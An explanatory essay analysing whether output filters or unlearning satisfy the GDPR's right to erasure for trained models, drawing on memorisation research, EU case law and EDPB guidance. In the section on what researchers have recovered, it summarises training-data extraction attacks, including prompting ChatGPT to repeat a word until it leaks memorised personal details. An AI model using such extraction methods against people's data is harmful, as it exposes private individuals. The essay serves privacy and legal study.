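# Does suppressing a model's output satisfy a legal duty to erase?

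## How training data enters a model, and what people ask to have removed

Language models and image generators learn from very large collections of text and pictures, mostly copied from the public web. The collections include home addresses, medical histories, novels and newspaper articles, and the people and publishers concerned sometimes object. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people in the European Union demand that a company erase their personal data, and authors and publishers can object under copyright law. A company can comply by deleting a row if the material is in a database, but a trained model has no such row, so the company often stops the model from producing the material instead. Whether that is enough depends partly on the law and partly on what the model holds.

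### From web page to weights

In an invented example, a woman's home address and illness appear on 40 web pages. A local newspaper covered a fundraiser for her treatment, other sites copied or rewrote the story, and members of a patients' forum quoted it. An organisation that crawls the web saves the pages in an archive. A dataset builder filters the archive into a dataset, and a developer downloads it and trains a model on it.

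Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) traced this route for CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images, in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. In a random 0.1% sample of the dataset, an automatic detector flagged about 370,000 captions for a possible address and about 8,900 for possible medical information. Many flags were false alarms, but the researchers also found real credit card and passport numbers. They also describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind. One of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset held only links.

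Training turns such a dataset into weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that comes next in the text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. In an example from Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), *The Files are in the Computer*, a model trained on enough fairy tales computes "time" as the most probable continuation of "once upon a". To write a text, a program picks a next token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

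Each of the woman's 40 pages changes a great many weights by a tiny amount, and millions of pages about other streets and patients change the same weights, so training doesn't put her address in one particular place. There is no way to find one training example in the weights and remove it cleanly, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The dataset is easier to deal with because the developer can search it for the 40 pages and delete them, but doing so doesn't change a model that already exists. Even the search is harder than it sounds, because people write the same address in many ways, as Gray and Smith (2025) record in *Technologist Roundtable*, their summary of a meeting between researchers and data protection regulators.

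### Memorisation and extraction

Most of what a model's weights retain from training is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual form of a newspaper story, but some is specific to individual pieces of training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Extraction means getting that copy out of the model.

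When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over long passages of its articles that ChatGPT had produced, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had got them by misusing the product. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that memorisation happens during training and that an output only reveals it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), which Cooper co-wrote with Hayes, Swanberg and others, denies in a footnote that models "contain" bitwise copies of their training data. The two statements are compatible, because a suitable prompt may produce the woman's address letter for letter even though nobody can open the file of weights and read it there. Researchers can measure how readily a model produces such text.

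The usual test for memorization gives a model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the rest. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran this test on 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a public training dataset. They prompted Pythia-6.9b, an open model trained on the Pile, with up to 80 of the tokens that came before each item. The model returned 13.6% exactly. The rate was nearly 20% for email addresses and about 3% for US phone numbers without a country code.

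This version of the test takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same result every time. Commercial products usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Hayes and colleagues show how much the fixed test can miss. In one example, a model had to complete a 50-token passage. It got the first 36 tokens right, but the true next token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from the passage and the test recorded a failure. With random sampling, each attempt had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

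The arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the woman's name, typed as a prompt, yields her address one time in a hundred (p = 0.01), ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. A hundred attempts have a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and it takes 299 to reach 95%. If p were 0.0001, a hundred attempts would have only about a 1% chance, and it would take about 6,900 to reach 50%. A tester can calculate p without making these attempts by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token of the address.

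Whether "the model contains her address" is therefore a matter of degree. For 10,000 emails from the Pile, Hayes and colleagues found that the fixed test extracted 1.3% from a mid-sized Pythia model, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04%. To check whether many attempts would produce any text by luck, they also tested emails from outside the training data. After 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the training emails had reached a 90% chance of appearing word for word, against 0.3% of the outside emails, so luck explains little of the result. They don't say which probability p and number of attempts n should count as extractable. A stock phrase may be harmless even if it comes out easily, but one appearance in a thousand attempts may be too many for a phone number, because anyone who gets the number can call it to find out whose it is.

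The value of p also depends on what the person asking already has. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted invented biographies in training data between 0 and 256 times and tried to recover the details. In a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for close to 100% accuracy when the attacker already held most of the biography. Accuracy was far lower when the attacker had only the name. This is somewhat reassuring for the woman on the 40 pages, who presumably fears a stranger with only her name. But rewording did not protect the people in the biographies. Among the larger models, at high numbers of copies, the one trained on paraphrases produced details from a name alone more often than the one trained on identical copies.

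Forty pages is more than 16, but the figure of 16 does not carry over to a commercial model. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies was memorised less strongly in a larger dataset, and commercial datasets run to many trillions of tokens. They also found that larger models memorise from fewer copies, which has the opposite effect. The woman's risk therefore can't be determined from the page count, and someone has to test the model in question.

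Models rarely reproduce such text in ordinary use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared everyday sentences as prompts with the openings of real training documents. Everyday sentences led to a long word-for-word copy in at most 3 of every 10,000 outputs, compared with 14 to 52 for document openings. Models given no prompt often reproduced about as much training text as models given document openings, though most of it was licences, code and templates. Barmina and colleagues warn that a low rate in ordinary use does not show that a model cannot reproduce a given document.

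### The model, the system and three demands

The public uses a system, and the model is one part of it. A developer surrounds the weights with an interface, standing instructions, input and output filters, and sometimes a search engine. The p of the last few paragraphs can therefore have one value for the system and another for the model. A filter that catches the woman's address may bring p close to zero for users of the system without changing the model's p. The model's p still applies to anyone who can run the weights without the filter, which for an openly published model means anyone with suitable hardware.

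How much that gap matters depends on what someone has asked for. The woman can demand erasure of her personal data, and her complaint covers the information about her however it is worded. The newspaper can demand removal of its article as a copyright work. Copyright protects the expression but not the facts, so a model that gave her address in different words would satisfy the newspaper but not her. A forum member who agreed to the use of his posts for training can withdraw that consent, and he objects to the use itself, even if no user ever sees a word he wrote. These demands can overlap because withdrawn consent is also a ground for erasure under Article 17, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods.

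### Removal and suppression

Developers and researchers often use "unlearning" for two different aims, removal and suppression, and achieving one does not achieve the other. Bogen and colleagues wrote their paper largely to distinguish them. Removal means eliminating the influence of specified training data from the weights. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely or keeping them from users, either with filters that don't change the weights or with changes to the weights that may leave traces of the data.

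Removal can fail to prevent an output because models generalise. Suppose the developer deletes all 40 pages and trains a new model from scratch. The new model can still produce a phone number that wasn't in its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. It can also infer facts about a person. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a user types in a person's address and demographic details, and the model, trained on data about similar people, makes a correct statement about that person's health. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs of him. Deleting more pictures would help, but the developer might have to delete many pictures of other cartoon mice to be sure the model couldn't draw him. Removal can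 also fail because the developer may have missed a page that contained the information.

Suppressing the woman's address with a filter, by contrast, leaves the weights that produce it unchanged, so a user who gets round the filter gets the address. The operator may even have to keep her details on file so that the filter can check outputs against them. The confusion of suppression with erasure persists in the technical literature. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) presents a method for classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) that leaves every weight unchanged. The paper calls the result "regulation-compliant data removal", but a paragraph later concedes that the data's influence may remain in the weights, where an attacker could expose it.

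Suppression can still be a good choice. Bogen and colleagues think the parties often care mainly about the output. For someone afraid of strangers at her door, a good filter may be more useful than a retrained model that can still guess her address. But the researchers suggest that suppression may be irrelevant to the forum member who has withdrawn consent.

Developers have five main technical responses to choose from:

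- Output blocking stops the system from showing the material, through filters, refusals or lists of names.
- Unlearning by fine-tuning trains the existing model further, so that the targeted material becomes improbable.
- Model editing changes selected weights directly, to alter a particular fact or association.
- Retraining builds all or part of the model again without the deleted data.
- Differential privacy limits, during the original training, how much any one record can change the result.

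Fine-tuning and editing are hard to classify as removal or suppression. Ren and colleagues sort methods by which of the two their designers intended, but they also review evidence that many methods meant to remove work more like suppression. Researchers at a July 2025 meeting, summarised by Gray and Smith, agreed that developers were not yet routinely retraining models or adjusting weights to meet removal demands, and that most were relying on filters.

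## What European data protection law means by erasure

The GDPR doesn't define "erase". Its definition of processing lists storage, erasure and destruction as separate operations, so erasure may not require physical destruction, but a company can hardly achieve it while still storing the data. A filter would give the woman on the 40 pages everything she can demand only if "erase" meant "stop showing". The rest of the word's meaning has to come from the structure of Article 17, the neighbouring rights, and decisions about search engines, an insurance company's records and a baptismal register. None of those decisions concerns a trained model.

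Article 17 helps her only if the model holds personal data about her. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that this must be assessed case by case. Suppose for now that the model does hold such data, because someone has extracted her address from it with the filters switched off.

### The grounds and the exceptions

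The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), places the duty on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. Under Article 17(1) a controller must erase a person's data "without undue delay" if any one of six grounds applies:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them.
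- The person withdraws the consent on which the processing rests, and the controller has no other legal ground for it.
- The person objects under Article 21, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds.
- The controller has processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase the data.
- A controller collected the data while offering an online service directly to a child.

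The woman never consented, so she has no consent to withdraw. Private companies that scrape the web to train generative models often rely on their legitimate interests instead, as the EDPB notes in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). To use that basis, a company must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's interests and rights do not take precedence. The woman can object to processing on that basis. Her illness may give her another route to erasure, because Article 9 forbids processing special categories of data, including health data, without a specific derogation. A developer without one has processed the data unlawfully.

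Article 11 of the GDPR releases a controller from erasure requests if it can show that it is unable to identify the person. A developer may rely on this by arguing that it can't find the person in the model's weights. But the exemption ends once the person supplies information that makes identification possible, and a name and address to try as prompts would seem to be enough.

Article 17(3) removes the duty to the extent that the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or official task, public health, legal claims, archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. The local newspaper can invoke freedom of expression for its story about the fundraiser. A developer would find it harder to show that processing a private patient's address is necessary for that purpose.

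The exception for research is more promising for some developers. It applies only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one woman's data from a training set of trillions of tokens would not seriously impair the research. A research group could reply that it can erase her data only by scrapping the model, which would end the project. That argument has some force for a university that has one model and can't afford another, but much less for a company selling a chatbot.

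### Where cost counts

Article 17(1) makes no allowance for cost or technical difficulty. Article 17(2) does, but it governs a different duty. A controller that has made personal data public and has to erase them must also take reasonable steps, given "available technology and the cost of implementation", to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. Article 19 has a similar limit. The controller must notify everyone to whom it has disclosed the data unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and must name those recipients if the person asks, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

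Under these provisions, a developer that has published weights containing the woman's address would have to make reasonable efforts to alert the people who downloaded them, and one that licensed the weights to a few business customers would have to notify each customer. Neither developer can recall the copies, and each recipient that is itself a controller then has to decide what its own duties to her are. A website that takes down one of her 40 pages should also try to alert whoever copied it, but its owner rarely knows who has crawled the site, so she would do better to write to the developer herself.

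The usual reading of this contrast is that lawmakers mentioned cost where they wanted it considered, as they also did in the duties on data protection by design (Article 25) and security (Article 32). German law supports this reading. Section 35 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets a controller restrict data instead of erasing them where the form of storage makes erasure impossible or disproportionately laborious, but only for non-automated processing, such as keeping paper files, and only where the person has little interest in erasure. A model can't qualify for that exception because its processing is automated.

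A developer facing the cost of a new training run can still argue that requiring one would be disproportionate. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and a recital in the GDPR describes data protection as a right that must be balanced against others. If the woman's claim rests on an objection, the developer can also put its own interests into the balance that Article 21 requires. But that balance concerns the developer's reasons for using her data, and having built a model from which data can't be removed is a weak one. No such balance applies if the developer processed the data unlawfully.

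### Restriction and objection

Article 18 gives people a weaker remedy than erasure, called restriction, which the GDPR defines as marking stored data so as to limit their processing in future. A person can demand it if they dispute the accuracy of the data and the controller is checking; if the processing is unlawful but they prefer restriction to erasure; if the controller no longer needs the data but they need them for a legal claim; or if they have objected to the processing and are waiting for the outcome. The controller may still store restricted data, but almost any other processing requires the person's consent or must be for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest.

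Recital 67 of the GDPR lists "making the selected personal data unavailable to users" as one way to restrict the processing of personal data, and that phrase fairly describes an output filter. This is probably the best textual argument against treating output suppression as erasure, since the lawmakers had this technique in mind and placed it under the right to restriction instead. Someone whose data a company has processed unlawfully may ask for restriction instead of erasure, but the company can't make that choice for her.

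A filter may not even achieve restriction. A developer that filters the woman's address still runs the same weights for every user. If those weights hold her data, the developer is arguably using the data, not just storing them. The developer would answer that a model writing a recipe doesn't use her address in any way that matters to her. The GDPR doesn't clearly settle the question, because it was written for records that a company can set aside.

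Article 21(1) lets a person object, on grounds relating to their particular situation, to processing that rests on legitimate interests or a public task. The controller must then stop processing the data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Article 17(1)(c) also makes the objection a ground for erasure.

### When the forum member withdraws consent

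The forum member's claim starts from Article 7 (*Conditions for consent*), which lets him withdraw his consent at any time. Withdrawal doesn't affect the lawfulness of what the developer did before it. The developer can therefore reasonably argue that the finished model is a lawful product, because the developer completed the training while his consent was in force. Similarly, a survey institute doesn't have to recalculate a published average when one respondent changes his mind.

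Keeping data is also processing, because the GDPR lists storage as a processing operation. Article 7(3) protects the developer from the charge that it should never have trained on the posts, but it gives no legal basis for keeping and running weights that still hold them. If lawful collection were enough to justify keeping data afterwards, the consent ground in Article 17 would be useless, since all data gathered with valid consent is lawfully collected.

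I think the reply is right about the law, but it doesn't dispose of the survey comparison.

The developer's argument succeeds to the extent that the weights are like an average, from which no one can learn anything about a single respondent. The weights are not like an average if a user can extract the forum member's posts from them, so the dispute depends largely on what the weights contain.

The developer could also look for another legal ground, since Article 17(1)(b) applies only where there is none. But under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, a controller must choose its legal basis before it collects the data, and it can't switch to legitimate interests when someone withdraws consent.

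Withdrawal of consent can also apply to companies that the person never dealt with. In *Proximus* (2022), a case about telephone directories, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that if several controllers rely on a single consent, the person can withdraw it by contacting any one of them, and that controller must pass the withdrawal on to the others. Much the same rule would apply to a forum that shared posts with a developer relying on one consent form.

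### The baptismal register in Ghent

The most direct discussion of what counts as erasure comes from a dispute over church records, which Rijo (2026) recounts in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase*. In March 2021, a Belgian man known as JM, baptised in Ghent in 1955, asked the diocese to delete every reference to him from its registers and archives. The diocese struck out his data but left them legible, and recorded that he had left the Church. He complained to the Belgian data protection authority, which in December 2023 ordered the diocese to erase the data within 30 days. The diocese appealed, and the Brussels Court of Appeal put five questions to the CJEU. One, as worded in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-12/25, Bisdom Gent* (2025), was whether an annotation in the margin satisfies the right to erasure "by analogy".

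Advocate General Laila Medina, an independent adviser who proposes solutions to the Court's judges, delivered her opinion on 1 October 2026. According to the CJEU's press release, *Abogada General Medina* (2026), she reasons that the GDPR applies because the register is a structured set of personal data, and that the autonomy of churches doesn't change this. In her view, the diocese could lawfully hold the entry until JM made his request, on the basis of its legitimate interests. He can still object, and the diocese may then continue to hold the entry only if it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds.

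*So argumentieren die EuGH-Schlussanträge zum Löschen im Taufbuch* (fxneumann, 2026), a post on a German blog about data protection in religious communities, reports that Medina explains how both can be true by separating two of the grounds in Article 17. A claim that processing was unlawful depends on whether the controller had a legal basis for it. An objection can create a duty to erase even if the controller had done nothing wrong until then, because the duty arises from the person's later act. Withdrawing consent is also a later act, so the same reasoning should help the forum member, although the Court was not considering his situation.

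In Medina's view, administering the sacraments can be a compelling ground, because the Catholic Church baptises a person only once and needs to know whom it has baptised. But the Belgian court must check whether keeping JM's entry is necessary for that purpose, and then weigh the Church's autonomy and religious freedom against JM's privacy and his own freedom of religion. It must consider his reasons and how a refusal would affect him, including any distress. Lintschinger (2026), in *Einmal katholisch getauft, für immer im Taufbuch gespeichert?*, objects that nobody should have to show psychological suffering to get data erased. The worry is fair, though Article 21(1) itself requires grounds relating to the person's particular situation.

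The diocese might still keep the entry for archiving or historical research. Medina reads both exceptions narrowly. Archiving must serve society as a whole, rest on a legal obligation to keep records, and give public authorities or the public some access. Historical research mainly means work by academic and research bodies. On that reading, a private developer's store of scraped pages would be unlikely to qualify as an archive.

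If none of these grounds holds, striking out the data but leaving them legible "does not constitute erasure under the GDPR". The diocese must then make enough of the data illegible that JM is no longer identified or readily identifiable. It may keep the information that a baptism took place at a certain place and time.

The diocese need not remove pages either. The Brussels court had asked whether it matters that the register is a physical book with entries on both sides of each leaf, so that cutting out one person's entry would damage someone else's. Medina answers that the diocese can conceal the relevant data and leave other information intact. The shared leaf affects how the diocese erases the data but does not excuse it from doing so. A developer who objects that training data are entangled in a model's weights is making the same kind of argument, although the entanglement is far more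 thorough.

Authorities have disagreed about baptismal registers. According to BvD's *Pursuing Religion Is a Fundamental Right, but So Is Data Protection*, the Irish authority accepted a supplementary statement next to the entry, while the Belgian one found lifelong processing unjustified where it was neither proportionate nor strictly necessary. According to fxneumann's *Löschen aus dem Taufbuch* (2026), COMECE, the commission of EU bishops' conferences, accepts Medina's conclusions that legitimate interest is the legal basis, that the Church's interest is compelling and that nobody has to remove pages, but rejects most of the others. It argues that the register documents historical events and isn't a list of members, that gaps would make other people's sacraments uncertain, and that a right to erase true facts because they cause distress could extend to many other historical records.

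Medina's opinion doesn't bind the judges, though they often follow their advocates general. They had not ruled by 5 December 2026, and InfoVaticana's *El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027* (2026) reports that a ruling should come in 2027.

### Search engines, where hiding is enough

Developers who rely on filters have a better precedent in search engine law. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed two notices of a property auction connected with Mario Costeja González's social security debts. In 2010 he complained that a Google search for his name still led to them. The Spanish data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but upheld the one against Google. In *Google Spain* (2014), decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the CJEU agreed that a search engine is itself a controller and may have to remove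 links from the results for a person's name, even if the linked page is lawful and stays online.

Delisting usually leaves the data with the search engine as well as on the source website. In guidelines finished in 2020, the EDPB accepted that delisting doesn't erase the data from the website or from the search engine's own index and cache. The page can still appear in searches that don't use the person's name. Google therefore complies with Article 17 while keeping the data and blocking certain queries. A developer who puts a name filter on a model would like to do roughly the same.

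The reason for that result doesn't carry over to models so easily. The Court was concerned that searches by name let anyone assemble a profile of a person from scattered pages, while other searches serve the public's interest in finding lawful publications. Delisting removes a page from the results for the person's name but leaves it available to other searches. The Court was balancing privacy against freedom of information, not offering an easier substitute for erasure. According to the same EDPB guidelines, a search engine must sometimes erase fully, for example when it has ignored a publisher's instruction not to index a page. A model's memorised copy of the woman's address doesn't help anyone find the newspaper article, and nobody has a legitimate need to retrieve the address with another prompt.

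*GC and Others* (2019) extended the law on search engines to special categories of data. Four people had asked Google to delist pages about, among other things, a link to the Church of Scientology and a conviction for sexual offences against children. The Court held that the ban on processing such data applies to search engines, but only within the framework of their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". If the ban applied in the ordinary way, search engines would have to check the whole web before indexing it. In practice, the duty arises when a person makes a request, and the search engine must then delist the page unless the link is strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information.

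In its draft scraping guidelines, adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026, the EDPB considers that *GC and Others* can be relevant to the "incidental and residual" collection of special-category data for training. The developer must have taken technical and organisational measures to prevent both the collection and the dissemination of such data, and must analyse its own case. Suitable measures for scraping in general include excluding websites that structurally contain certain types of data, filtering the collected data, and limiting memorisation and regurgitation by the model.

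This could deprive the woman of unlawful processing as a ground for erasure, because a developer that scraped the story of her illness by accident, despite proper precautions, may not have broken Article 9. But the draft concerns whether collecting the data was lawful. It doesn't extend delisting to models as a form of erasure. In *GC and Others*, the Court used "capabilities" mainly to determine when a search engine's duty begins, not to reduce what the search engine must do after a request. A developer that relies on the phrase would have to accept that the woman's request triggers the duty.

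### Anonymisation as erasure

Austria's data protection authority took a more flexible view of erasure in a decision of December 2018. A man had asked an insurance company to delete his data. The company deleted some and replaced his name and contact details in the rest with those of an invented customer. He wanted everything deleted, but the authority decided for the company. It held that a controller may choose how to erase data and that removing the link between the data and the person is one way, provided that neither the controller nor anyone else can restore the link without disproportionate effort. The authority did not require complete irreversibility, so the possibility that some future technique might reconstruct the data did not make the erasure inadequate.

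Effort also matters under the Austrian decision, but a controller can use the decision only to argue that the data has become so hard to recover that the possibility can be disregarded, not that erasure is too expensive. This is close to Medina's test of whether the person remains "readily identifiable", and to the GDPR's approach to anonymity, which considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, including their cost and the available technology.

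In 2025, the European Data Protection Board coordinated an enforcement action in which 32 data protection authorities examined how controllers handle erasure requests. The recurring problems included missing internal procedures, uncertainty about how long to keep data, difficulty with backups, and anonymisation too weak to substitute for deletion. Controllers were therefore overestimating anonymisation even in ordinary databases, where they can at least see which fields they have overwritten.

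### Which comparison fits a model

An output filter works much like delisting, but the Ghent register is the better legal comparison. The diocese holds JM's data itself, for its own purposes, and wants to satisfy him with a mark that leaves the data in place. A developer that uses a filter also holds the data itself and leaves them in place. If the diocese clipped a sheet of paper over the entry instead of drawing a line through it, visitors couldn't read the name, but the diocese could lift the sheet whenever it liked. Medina did not consider this case, but it would be hard to say that the sheet makes JM no longer readily identifiable to the diocese. A developer can switch off its filter just as easily, and the Austrian test covers recovery by the controller as well as by outsiders.

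The developer's strongest answer is that a set of weights, unlike a struck-out name, can't be read at a glance. If the unfiltered model produces the woman's address only once in ten million attempts, it would be odd to call her readily identifiable from it. That may well be right, but then the developer complies because of the state of the weights, since the filter doesn't affect the developer's own ability to recover the data. The filter does affect whether outsiders can recover it, unless the developer has published the weights.

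Changing the weights is easier to defend under these tests. Neither Medina nor the Austrian authority requires every trace to disappear. Medina would let the diocese keep the page and the fact of a baptism, and the Austrian insurer kept the overwritten records. A developer could likewise keep a model that had learned from the woman's pages if it changed the weights enough that no one, including the developer, could recover her address without disproportionate effort. The developer would have to show this by testing the weights, because a chatbot's refusal to give the address is not evidence that the address can't be recovered.

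## Whether a model's weights contain personal data

A developer's simplest answer to the woman on the 40 pages is that its model contains no data about her. If that is true, she can ask the developer to delete its copies of the pages and to stop its chatbot from naming her street, but she has no claim on the weights. The only remaining dispute may then be about a filter. If the model does contain her data, the filter hides data that the developer still holds.

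Francis, Do and Gray write in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that a company that buys or licenses a model containing personal data would take on the same duties as one that buys a large database of such data.

### The argument from tokens

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German state authority, concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data and that merely keeping one on a server is not processing under the GDPR. In its view, people can still ask for access, correction or erasure, but only for a system's inputs and outputs, and the developer must also respect their rights during training.

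The argument starts with the Commissioner's example of a program that splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and turns each into a number. During training, the model learns how tokens relate to each other, for instance that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does ("Mühe" is German for effort). That is a fact about German, not about anyone called Mia Müller. The Commissioner contrasts it with things the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike "ller", each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one.

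Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report containing only aggregated results. Francis and colleagues report that the authority accepted that attacks on some models can re-identify people. It would treat a successful attack as a data breach but still wouldn't class the model as personal data.

The Müller example considers only two tokens, but a model's predictions depend on all the text so far. Given the woman's name and the start of a sentence about where she lives, a model that has memorised one of her pages assigns a high probability to the tokens of her street and a low one to those of other streets. This regularity is about one person even though no single weight refers to her, just as a printed address can refer to her even though no single letter of it does.

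The Hamburg Commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key restores an encrypted text completely while nothing restores the whole training set from the weights. This is true, but the woman is asking only about her own data, which the weights could still contain even if most of the training set can't be recovered. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) treats the prompt as the key and says that whether anyone is reasonably likely to use it depends on the application.

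The Commissioner's other argument relies on CJEU case law, under which a person is identifiable only through means that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Extracting personal data from a model takes expertise and time, and an attacker needs the original training data to confirm that an output is genuine. Getting round a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany. Unlike the argument about tokens, this one can be tested by experiment.

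### What researchers have recovered

Early experiments showed that training text could be extracted from a language model. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and selected 1,800 that showed statistical signs of memorisation. Of these, 604 were copies of training text, including 46 that gave the names of people outside news stories and 32 that gave contact details. GPT-2 had not been fine-tuned, which matters because the Hamburg Commissioner says that fine-tuned models occasionally reproduce training data.

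Two years later, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others attacked ChatGPT, a commercial product with safeguards. They told it to repeat a single word forever, but after a while it stopped and sometimes produced training text instead. Queries costing about $200 yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, and 16.9% of the outputs that the researchers tested contained memorised personal details.

The Hamburg Commissioner replies in a footnote that the $200 covered only the queries, not the expertise, the working time or the comparison of the outputs with nine terabytes of text. This is fair as an account of what the research cost, but the researchers needed the nine terabytes to prove that the text came from the training data. A stranger who wants to find the woman does not need that proof, because he can check an address by going there.

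Newer results are more mixed. The 2026 test by Subramani and colleagues relied on training text that a stranger usually doesn't have, and the biographies that Wei and colleagues planted were much harder to recover from a name alone. This evidence suggests that an attacker can extract some people's details from an unfiltered model at modest cost, but can't reliably extract those of a person chosen in advance.

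In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the law professor Pesch (2025) argues that publicly available general-purpose models hold personal data because researchers constantly try to extract such data from them and succeed. For Pesch, it is enough that this works for some people. Pesch adds that chatbot users can do it with a prompt as simple as "Who is ...". That prompt works for politicians and actors, whose details appear on thousands of pages, so its success is weak evidence that a model holds a private patient's data. Still, the commissioner had accepted, when opening the consultation (BfDI, 2025), that language models can reproduce personal information word for word.

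The Hamburg Commissioner may no longer hold its 2024 view. Pesch, citing two independent sources, reports that the Commissioner expressly abandoned it at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's use of personal data for training.

### The EDPB's test

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not, and that authorities should assess each model individually. Some models clearly fall within the definition, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice. In others, the EDPB considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even though nobody designed the model to supply them. It adds that information can relate to a person even when its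 encoding hides the connection, which rebuts most of the argument from tokens.

A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about them from the model is insignificant for all the people whose data went into training. This applies both to extracting the data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, and to obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the training data, how the model was released, the other information an attacker may have, the cost and time involved, and the available technology.

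The EDPB doesn't say what chance of extraction counts as insignificant. Because that chance rises with each attempt, a developer also has to decide how many attempts are reasonably likely, and the EDPB gives no figure for that either. It does accept that the answer depends on who can access the model. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than one that an unknown number of people can download and attack in unknown ways.

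An output filter helps with only half of this test. The EDPB lists output measures among those a developer may rely on, since they can make queries less likely to yield personal data. But it notes that they may make no difference to someone with direct access to the model, and it tells authorities to consider direct access too. The developer always has that access. A filter alone therefore can't make a model anonymous if anyone with direct access can readily extract someone's address from the weights.

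### What the developer must be able to show

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to be able to prove it. Ideally, according to the EDPB, its file includes:

- any impact assessments, or the reasons for not making one, and the advice of its data protection officer;
- the sources of the training data and the measures it took to reduce the risk of identification for each;
- the attacks it expected, and who tested the model against them, when, how and with what results;
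- measurements of how likely re-identification is by current methods;
- what it told customers and the people concerned about the remaining risks.

Passing a test is evidence only that a model resists the attacks in that test. If an authority can't confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance. So the developer can't safely treat the weights as anonymous while telling the woman that nobody knows what they contain.

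Pesch wants authorities to use this rule more by requiring companies to run their own studies and publish results that others can follow, and criticises the Cologne court for relying on unsupported assertions when it weighed interests in the Meta case. How often authorities demand such proof will depend a good deal on Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads the supervision of many large technology companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025, most of it voluntary discussion with companies before a launch. The report has separate parts on documentation, the right to object and data minimisation, but none on erasing data from a trained model.

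### If the training was unlawful

In Hamburg's view, training a model unlawfully doesn't make it unlawful for anyone to use the finished model. The EDPB agrees only where the model is anonymous. If someone can demonstrate that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, however the developer got the training data. An authority can still act against the original training.

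If the model retains personal data, the unlawful training can affect whether later use of the model is lawful. A developer that relies on legitimate interests to run the model must count the earlier breach against itself in the balancing test. Another company that deploys the model should first check appropriately whether it was developed through unlawful processing. That company can hardly claim ignorance if an authority or court has already found an infringement. Filters can help it in the balancing test, particularly if it can't bypass them.

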